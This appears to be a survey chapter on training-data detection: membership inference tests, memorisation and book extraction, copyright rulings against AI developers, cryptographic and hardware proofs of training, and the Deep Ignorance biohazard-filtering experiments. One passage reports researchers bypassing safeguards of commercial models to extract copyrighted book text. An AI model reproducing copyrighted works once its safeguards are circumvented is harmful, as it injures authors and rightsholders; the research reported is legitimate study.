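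Methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data score lower on fairer tests. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data (a member) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, then tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best method averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed scores by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between the best method and guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026), which compared texts used before a given point in training with texts scheduled for later, also found limited success.

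A tester with more resources might do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA at a scale nobody had tried. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It reached 0.797 for a model trained on its data ten times, but developers of large models commonly train on the data once.

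Banaei and colleagues ran the most controlled test so far. They used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute for AI has published its training data, its recipe and the exact order of the data. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the official training, replacing about 0.2 per cent of the text blocks with their own documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, choosing one document from each pair by coin flip. The institute's original model, whose training data differed only in the replaced blocks, served as the control.

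The team inserted one document from each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents once. On average, the inserted document became about 2.2 per cent more probable per token relative to its partner, and it gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs. But documents varied so much that the effect was rarely enough to identify an individual inserted document. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the test identified 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8 per cent.

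Accusations based on a test with those rates would be unreliable. If half of 1,000 suspected documents were in the training data, the plainer test would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 5. If only 1 in 500 were, which is close to the share of blocks the team had replaced, more than 99 of every 100 documents it flagged would not have been in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that LiRA's precision falls well below its earlier near-perfect level when members are rarer and the target model has not overfitted.

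How easily a text can be detected depends on its source and on how often it is repeated. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Length did not help much. Scores for papers improved up to about 4,000 tokens and hardly at all after that, which suggests that books gain little from being longer. Repetition helped a great deal. The test caught 6 per cent of papers inserted once, 14 per cent of those inserted twice, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, though the figures for repeated papers are rough because each of those groups had only about 100 pairs. A bestseller that pirate sites and fans have copied all over the web is therefore much easier to detect than a novel that sold 2,000 copies.

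### One book or a whole catalogue

A publisher with many titles is in a better position than a single author, because averaging over documents cancels much of the noise. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been used, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number depends on the model available for comparison:

| What the tester can compare the model with | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
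|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 at best | not calculated |
| The published model from just before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

An outsider testing a commercial model is usually in the first row, and could reach the third only with the developer's data and recipe.

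The publisher also needs a suitable comparison group of works that were not in the training data. In the experiment, scientific papers that the team had never inserted became about 4.3 per cent more probable per token because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper made it only about 2.3 per cent more probable per token than its partner. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that had never been in the data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A crime fiction publisher that compared its catalogue with cookery books could make the same mistake, and adding more titles would not correct it.

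The experiment covers one small model at one late stage of training. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved between 1 and 13 billion parameters but not between 13 and 32 billion, so results for much larger models may be somewhat better, but probably not dramatically so.

### Why a high score does not prove use

Even a test with good published error rates may not be usable against a particular company. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an accuser has to show how often her test would flag a model that had not trained on her book. To measure this, she would need to train such models the way the developer trained the real one. She does not know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and she could not afford the computation if she did. She therefore cannot bound the false positive rate, and the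 developer can always reply that the score arose by chance.

The usual substitutes do not solve this. Testing on books published after the model was finished brings back the problem of newer topics. It also does not show that the model trained on an older book, because that book might by chance be easier for the model than every new one. Comparing an author's published novel with an unpublished draft, which the model cannot have seen, is inconclusive because the model may have learned about the novel from reviews, quotations and discussion without training on the book itself.

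Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag texts that merely resemble a training text. They describe how a company accused in court on the basis of such a test could run it on similar texts that it had never used, show the judge how many the test flagged, and discredit the accuser's expert.

The experiment on OLMo 2 partly counters the argument of Zhang and colleagues, since it produced the model they say nobody can sample. It was possible because the Allen Institute had published everything. Retraining with a different data order worked almost as well as the exact comparison, so an accuser would not need to know the order. The accuser would still need the same mixture of data, which developers of closed models keep secret. The argument therefore still applies to the models that authors most want to test.

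### Planted numbers

Zhang and colleagues propose planting something random in a text before publication. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article it puts online. Later it would measure how probable the model finds that number compared with the other possible ones. A model that never saw the article has no reason to prefer the real number, so the false positive rate can be calculated without training anything:

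false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of possible strings, and the newspaper makes an accusation only if the real string ranks among the model's top *k*. With a billion possible strings and *k* = 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Watermarks work on a similar principle, but they change the data itself instead of adding a string to it.

The number must be inserted before publication, so the method cannot be used for books that are already in print. The newspaper also needs access to the model's token probabilities, through open weights or a suitable interface. The model must memorize a meaningless number, and the weak effect of a single insertion in OLMo 2 suggests that it often would not. A developer's cleaning software might also remove the number. A successful test shows that the article was in the training data, but the developer may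 have got it from another site that copied the page with the number.

### Memorisation as a probability

The other method that Zhang and colleagues consider sound is to recover a long passage of the text from the model. This requires no retraining, because a model not trained on a page of a novel would have a negligible chance of producing that page word for word.

That chance can be calculated. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. If every token of a 50-token passage has probability *p*, the model returns the passage with probability *p*⁵⁰:

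| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 450 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a quadrillion | about 2.6 quadrillion |

The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, whether those tokens are easy or difficult to predict. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.9 can therefore still hardly ever reproduce a long passage. There is no sharp line between memorised and unmemorised passages, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, and the share of a book that counts as memorised depends on that choice.

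A membership test can detect a text that cannot practically be extracted from the model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Failure to extract a book is therefore very weak evidence that the developer did not use it.

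### How much of a book comes back

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 open-weight models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could reproduce almost the whole novel verbatim. The procedure involved no randomness, so anyone who repeated it would get the same text.

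These results undermine the sweeping claims on both sides of the copyright lawsuits. The fact that a model can reproduce *Harry Potter* does not show that it contains another author's book, and a developer whose model failed to reproduce many books cannot conclude that it contains none.

Commercial models are harder to examine because outsiders can reach them only through the company's own service. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) nevertheless reports extracting text from such models, in tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. For the first *Harry Potter* book, Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Some attempts to extract books failed. The researchers also tuned the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible, so the results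 show what a determined person can obtain but are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

If a model reproduces the text of a book, that is strong evidence that it trained on those words, but it doesn't show which file they came from. The developer may have bought the book, downloaded it from a pirate library or collected it in pieces from web pages. The source can matter legally. In the largest American case so far, the use of pirated copies led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

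### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 a group of authors including Andrea Bartz sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, treated each thing the company had done with books separately. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", particularly if it is transformative, meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) lists his conclusions:

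- Training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use.
- Buying printed books and scanning them for the company's research library was fair use.
- Downloading millions of books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and keeping them in a general library, was not.

The third conclusion rested on facts in the company's own records that no test of Claude could have revealed. A novel leaves the same trace in a model whether the developer bought or pirated the file, and a pirated book kept in the company's library but never used for training leaves no trace. According to court documents cited in TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), the library held more than seven million pirated books.

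A trial on damages was due in December 2025. The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that Anthropic could have owed hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled instead, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the agreement final approval on 20 July 2026. The fund pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 listed works, before legal fees and division between rightsholders. By April 2026, claims covered 91.3 per cent of the works.

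The settlement covers only past copying of the listed books, so authors can still sue over other books, future conduct or text that Claude generates. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Piracy Settlement Gets Final Approval*, the judge overruled all 54 objections, including requests that Anthropic attribute its sources or delete its models. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately. The fair use ruling also stands, and under it an author whose book Anthropic bought and scanned has no claim over the training, even if she can prove it took place.

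In a parallel case, Kadrey v. Meta, the judge ruled for Meta on fair use, based on the arguments the authors had presented. The authors are now pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded copyrighted works through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually also upload parts of it to others. That claim, too, will depend on Meta's records.

### Does a model contain a copy?

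If a model itself counts as a copy of a book, the book's author may have a claim in any country where a company distributes the model, wherever the training took place. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other and disagreed on whether a model can count as a copy of a work.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so GEMA did not have to prove it, but they disagreed about the legal consequences. ChatGPT had returned large parts of the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple questions. The court found the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, and concluded that the lyrics were present in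 the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It held that a copy stored as probabilities is still a copy, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model it was.

OpenAI relied on the European exception for analysing works by computer, from which rightsholders can opt out. As Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains, the judges held that the exception covers temporary copies made for analysis but not lasting copies in a model. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who had asked for it. OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says that models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies of the training data that anyone could call up.

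In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* notes that Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures for training, but argued that it did so outside the United Kingdom. Stability had kept limited records, which made it hard for Getty to establish where the copying had happened, and Getty dropped that part of its case. Getty also dropped its claim about the generated pictures after Stability agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about.

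The High Court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion never had. She let Getty appeal on this point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

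The two courts disagreed about the law, but they also had different evidence. The Munich judges could compare nine original texts with what ChatGPT had returned. By the end of the London trial, the claim about generated pictures was no longer part of the case, and the judge had to consider the model in general. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that there is no good general answer to whether a model contains the works it was trained on. Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* in any practical sense, but does not contain most other books. A court could more sensibly ask, for each work, how likely the model is to return it and how much effort that takes.

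A Munich court went further in 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original and still count as copies. The judges found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing its download restrictions. They also applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected the fair use defence. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* quotes GEMA as saying that Suno had admitted before the lawsuit to training on works by GEMA's members. Suno disagrees with the ruling and is considering an appeal.

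In all of these cases, the developers either did not dispute using the works or had documented the use in their own files, so no claimant needed a membership test. The cases are therefore of limited help to authors when a developer denies using their work.

### Filters against verbatim copying

Developers can reduce their legal risk by preventing a model from returning long passages of its training data. One way is to refuse particular requests, as Stability did, but this works only for requests that someone has already complained about. According to Mondaq's account, Stability's refusals were probably not much of a victory for Getty.

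A more general filter compares the model's output with an index of protected texts, matching much as OLMoTrace does, and stops the answer when a long enough run of words matches. If the developer sets the minimum length too short, the filter blocks proverbs, legal formulas and legitimate quotations, and if it is too long, whole paragraphs get through.

Any filter of this kind fails when the wording changes slightly. Shi and colleagues used runs of 13 tokens to check for overlap with the training data. A passage of 25 tokens contains 13 such runs, all of which include the middle token, so replacing that token reduces the matches from 13 to none, although a reader would hardly notice the change. A translation or close paraphrase shares few if any runs with the original, while keeping its plot, characters and order of events.

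The Munich court found that ChatGPT's answers infringed the rights in the lyrics even though some contained invented passages, because the originals were still recognisable. A filter that looks for identical words therefore lets through some text that a court would treat as a copy. Comparing meaning instead, with embeddings for example, would catch more paraphrases but would also block summaries and reviews that anyone may write. Developers may soon have stronger reasons to try to catch paraphrases. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court thinks Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright.

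An output filter leaves the memorised text in the model. If the Munich court is right that the parameters themselves hold a copy, the infringement remains even when the output is blocked. The filter does make the infringement harder to prove, because verbatim text is the best evidence an author can get from a closed model without the developer's help.

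## Proofs of training data: cryptography and attested hardware

In the lawsuits over books and pictures, the decisive facts came from the developers' own files, and the European summaries are declarations that nobody audits. Several research groups have therefore proposed ways for a developer to prove what it trained on, even to someone who suspects it of lying. The developer would first lock its dataset against later changes, which takes little computation. It would then have to show that the model came from that dataset and no other. Researchers have managed this only for small models and short fine-tuning runs, and with gaps.

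### Committing to a dataset

Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same cryptographic hash, so a developer that publishes a hash commits itself to one file without revealing it. To commit to a whole dataset, it can build a Merkle tree. With four documents, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each document.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
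3. It joins the two new hashes and hashes them again. This last hash is the root, which the developer publishes.

To prove that C is in the dataset, the developer hands over C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The checker rebuilds the root from these and compares it with the published one, without seeing A, B or D. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a dataset of a billion documents has about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte at the usual 32 bytes each. The final mix for Olmo 3 is roughly 24 terabytes of text, and a program that hashes a gigabyte a second would get through it in about seven hours.

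Proving that a document is absent also requires the developer to sort the documents by hash before building the tree. Suppose a dataset has the hashes 12, 27, 58 and 91, and a novel's hash is 40. The developer shows that 27 and 58 are adjacent in the tree, which leaves no room for 40. The checker also needs to know that the whole list is in order, because a dishonest developer could otherwise hide 40 after 91. An auditor can check the order from the hashes without reading any documents.

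Even then, the proof covers only one exact file. If someone deletes a comma from the novel, its hash might become 83, and a developer that trained on this version could truthfully prove that 40 is missing. This could easily happen by accident, because copies of a book on the web differ in their line breaks and page headers, and a developer's cleaning software changes them again. LAION's cleanup had the same weakness. An auditor needs the text itself to look for near-copies.

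The commitment also does not link the dataset to any model. A developer could publish the root of a clean dataset and train on something else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, gives the example of a developer that trains on its own scraped data first and then on the trust's data. Every inclusion proof would be valid, but none would reveal the scraped data.

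### Checking saved checkpoints

Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use these to check a developer's account of a training run:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes, adds a short random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed.
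2. A public random number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
4. It gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed, runs quick tests on all the checkpoints and retrains a few stretches of the run to see whether it gets the same weights.

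The seed makes it hard to invent a false training history, because changing a single character anywhere in the dataset produces an unrelated document order, which would not match the checkpoints. Without the seed, a developer could claim that training started from weights very close to the finished model's, or arrange harmless documents in an order that steered the weights toward the values it wanted.

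The quick tests rely on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The researchers measure this for a document *d* and a checkpoint *W* as:

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

At each checkpoint, the model's memorization should jump for the documents it has supposedly just seen. Membership inference uses a similar signal and is weak for single documents. Here the verifier can average over many documents and compare the checkpoints before and after the model trained on them, so the pattern is much clearer.

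Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also tested published models with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests detected a run spliced together from two others, as well as checkpoints that nobody had trained. If run on 1 per cent of the documents, the tests would add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining.

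Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. The researchers added code from GitHub to one stretch of the run, making up 5 per cent of that stretch. This came to about 25 million tokens, the length of about 250 novels at 100,000 tokens each. The memorisation test missed it, but the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount, and retraining the stretch confirmed that something was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places, and so cannot yet detect copyright violations. A developer could also hide the unusual weight change by replacing some declared documents with undeclared ones.

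The method does not work for reinforcement learning either, because the developer does not know the data in advance and so cannot derive a seed from it. It would therefore not cover the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and don't claim they are provably secure.

### Replaying a random sample

More recent work checks the training calculations more strictly, mostly for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the company records every update, commits to the records and seals them. The auditor waits until the records are sealed before choosing some updates at random, then loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the calculation. Choi and colleagues had to tolerate small differences, because the same training code gives slightly different results each time on ordinary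 hardware. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of the arithmetic and reproduced 2,100 updates exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

If an auditor checks *s* of *N* updates and *k* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

C(*N*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *N*. An auditor who checks 10 updates in a run of 200 has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single false update. The chance of catching at least one rises to 23 per cent if five are false and 41 per cent if ten are. A provider that slips in one bad batch will usually go undetected unless the auditor checks most of the run.

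Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of finding tampering by concentrating on updates with abnormal reported losses or unusually large weight changes. Compared with choosing updates uniformly, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent when the provider had tampered with the learning rate, but increased it by 38 per cent when the provider had skipped updates. The researchers also set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the tampering was, which a real auditor would not have.

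The prototype does not yet include proofs that each batch came from the customer's dataset. The audit also accepts harmful data if it was in the dataset both sides agreed on.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replaying a run requires someone to see the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here, the statement is that running a given training program on the dataset behind one commitment produces the weights behind another.

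The developer converts the whole calculation into equations between polynomials, commits to the values in them, and proves that the equations hold at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so if the checker chooses from about 2²⁵⁴ points, a false equation has almost no chance of passing. Some operations do not fit this form, such as softmax, which turns a model's scores into proportions. For these, the developer must show that the results come from a public table.

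The proof would close the gap that a Merkle tree leaves, since undeclared data would change the weights and break the equations. It depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, not on anyone's honesty. But the developer has to prove every step of every update, including the backward pass that computes the corrections. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that does this for an image classifier and combines the proofs for successive updates into one short proof.

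For language models, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) reduces the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) describes proving every backward pass of a large language model as impractical, and instead proves the finished model's score on a text. The table gives the largest model in each work.

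| Work | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training update | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds, plus 218 for the commitment | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning update on one example | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds, plus 554 for the commitments | 3.7 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour once per model | Under half a second |

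At Kaizen's speed, proving the 650,000 or more updates in Olmo 3's pretraining would take 18 years, even if Olmo 3 were as small as Kaizen's image classifier. Olmo 3 has about 3,000 times as many parameters. Proving fine-tuning is closer to practical. At the speed Liao and colleagues measured on their slowest model, 1,000 examples processed one at a time would take about nine days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per update, or 47 hours for 10,000 updates, though doubling the number of added weights nearly doubled the time.

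A proof of fine-tuning does not show what data the frozen weights were trained on. A hospital could verify that a company had fine-tuned a model on its approved records and still not know whether the original model had been trained on pirated textbooks.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) makes the proof much faster by proving a weaker claim. An authority signs a dataset, and the developer proves a cryptographic link between the dataset and the model without proving each training update. The paper reports proofs in under a second and describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model was exposed to the dataset. This guarantee does not show whether the model was also trained on other data, which is what an author or regulator most wants to know.

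An auditor could use the proof by Liang and colleagues to obtain a reliable loss for one chapter of a novel from a secret model. The proof does not cover training data, however, so this would still be a membership test, with the same uncertainty as the tests on open models. The researchers also calculated the speeds by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations on artificial inputs.

If an auditor may see the data, repeating the training is far more efficient than proving it cryptographically. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that its method, in which a trusted third party repeats the training, is about 220 times as efficient as Kaizen on the same kind of image model.

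### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or alter through ordinary software. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. A remote verifier can compare this hash with that of the expected program. If the program hashes the dataset it reads and the weights it writes, and signs both hashes, the verifier has a record linking the dataset to the weights.

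Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built such a system at Intel Labs, whose parent company makes these processors. Each stage, from data preparation to deployment, produces a signed record that contains the hashes of earlier records. The system stores the records in a Merkle tree that accepts additions but no changes. It added less than 8 per cent to the time needed to fine-tune BERT, a small language model from 2018. *Atlas* also cites a study that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in protected environments with less than 10 per cent overhead.

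That is far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof needs, but most large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), where Spoczynski and colleagues found support for attestation lacking. Nvidia has since extended it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between chips and release the keys only after attestation succeeds. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), puts the overhead at under 7 per cent for running an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for answering requests, but training makes chips exchange much more data.

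Many data centres also have older equipment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that the most widely available protected environments are on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. It proposes leaving the heavy calculation to an unprotected GPU and having the protected processor repeat a random sample of it.

Attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the chip's security. *Atlas* does not cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. This is a serious omission when a developer trains in its own data centre, because the developer is the party under suspicion and could spend months trying to extract a key from the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, a separate processor in a sealed case that would destroy its secrets if anyone opened the case.

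A signed record of one run also cannot show that the developer did no further training on other data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests proving this by accounting for all the computing in a data centre. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the signed records add up to 700,000, the developer must explain the other 20,000, which would be enough for secret fine-tuning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes chips that cannot start without software that issues such records, so that a developer could not skip or delete one. But this accounting covers only the chips that inspectors know about.

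### Signed labels

Provenance labels are attached to the data and record its origin before any training starts. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose manifests are signed statements about a file's origin and edit history. Photographers and news organisations were among the first to use them, and *Atlas* uses the same format for datasets and models. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published a standard set of fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses.

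A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. If a data broker scrapes a million photographs and signs a label stating that it licensed them, the signature is still valid. A buyer can later use the label as evidence against the broker, but it doesn't protect the photographers. Most web pages have no such label, so a missing one means little.

Similar records can accompany finished models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims about a model's data, code and settings, tied to the hash of the released file so that nobody can attach them to another model. How much these claims can be trusted depends on who holds the signing key. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a signed list of what went into a training run. In its prototype, the platform signs everything with a single key, so an outsider has to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer.

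### Who could demand proof

Customers who pay for fine-tuning are in the best position to ask for proof. They can write an audit into the contract, and since the data is theirs, the provider has less to keep secret. This probably explains why so much of the work since 2025 concerns fine-tuning.

Regulators have more power but face stronger objections. To check a run with the method of Choi and colleagues, a regulator would need the developer's data, code and weights, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Developers already resist naming their datasets. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the check on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, with the developer disclosing only hashes beforehand. Retraining every model in full is not feasible, because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

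Publishing a Merkle root would be much easier. The European AI Office could ask for one with each summary. The root would take a few hours to compute and would reveal nothing useful to a competitor. If a court or the AI Office later asked for the dataset, the developer would have to produce the one it had committed to. The developer could still have committed to a false dataset, so the root would mainly prevent developers from rewriting their records after a dispute began.

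Governments that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty would need the strongest kind of proof, which is also the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists cryptographic proofs of training as needing further research and development. Attested chips are closer to use, but a government is unlikely to accept signatures that depend on a manufacturer under its rival's jurisdiction.

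Regulators may care less about which documents a dataset contains than about whether any are dangerous. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could certify whether a dataset includes material relevant to building weapons. A classifier could scan the data inside the protected area and sign its result, so no inspector would have to read the documents. The certificate would prove that the classifier ran on the committed data, but the classifier could have missed dangerous documents.

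## Removing biological-weapons knowledge before training: the Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of what a model still knows after its training data has been filtered. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to remove hazardous biology from a training corpus, then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which inference-time filters cannot protect.

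### Choosing what to remove

The corpus held 410 million English web documents, about 500 billion tokens. To recognise the hazardous ones, the team used material from WMDP, a collection of tests and texts that experts built to measure knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Its biology part includes 24,453 research papers on subjects such as modifying viruses, and 66,360 on general biology. The first group serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its papers are harmless enough for researchers to work with openly, but close enough to dangerous knowledge that a method that removes what they teach might also remove the dangerous knowledge.

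The filter had two steps:

1. **Blocklist.** Meta's Llama 3.3 read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. A second check and a frequency test left 6,178 terms. Software then flagged every document with at least two of them.
2. **Classifier.** ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored each flagged document in pieces. The pipeline deleted the document if any piece scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

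The list includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and the name of an enzyme found in most genetics laboratories. A paper on inherited disease could easily contain two such terms. The list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous test documents, but only 44 per cent of the test documents it flagged were hazardous. In the web corpus it flagged 8.42 per cent of documents, about 35 million. Run on these with an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed only 0.94 per cent of the corpus, so by that measure about eight in nine flagged documents were harmless.

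The team preferred to delete too much rather than too little. Its "strong" filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged. Its "weak" filter did the same for the main corpus, but added the classifier for a final training stage of 50 billion tokens, which contained more science and more worked questions. With the classifier, the filter kept almost half of the flagged documents, so it removed 4.96 per cent of documents at that stage instead of 9.36 per cent.

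About two-thirds of the small amount of computation that the full filter needed went into having Llama label and write examples for the classifier.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach that total. Because the models shared the same design and settings, the team could attribute differences between them to the data. One run took about five days on 128 chips, which is why few groups outside large companies have tried this.

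### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's biology test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Much higher scores are possible without reading the questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three language models that saw only the options scored between 50 and 55 per cent. Deep Ignorance therefore drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question. It also uses a second version of the test that shows the model the question without the options, then takes as its answer whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability.

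| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final stage ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

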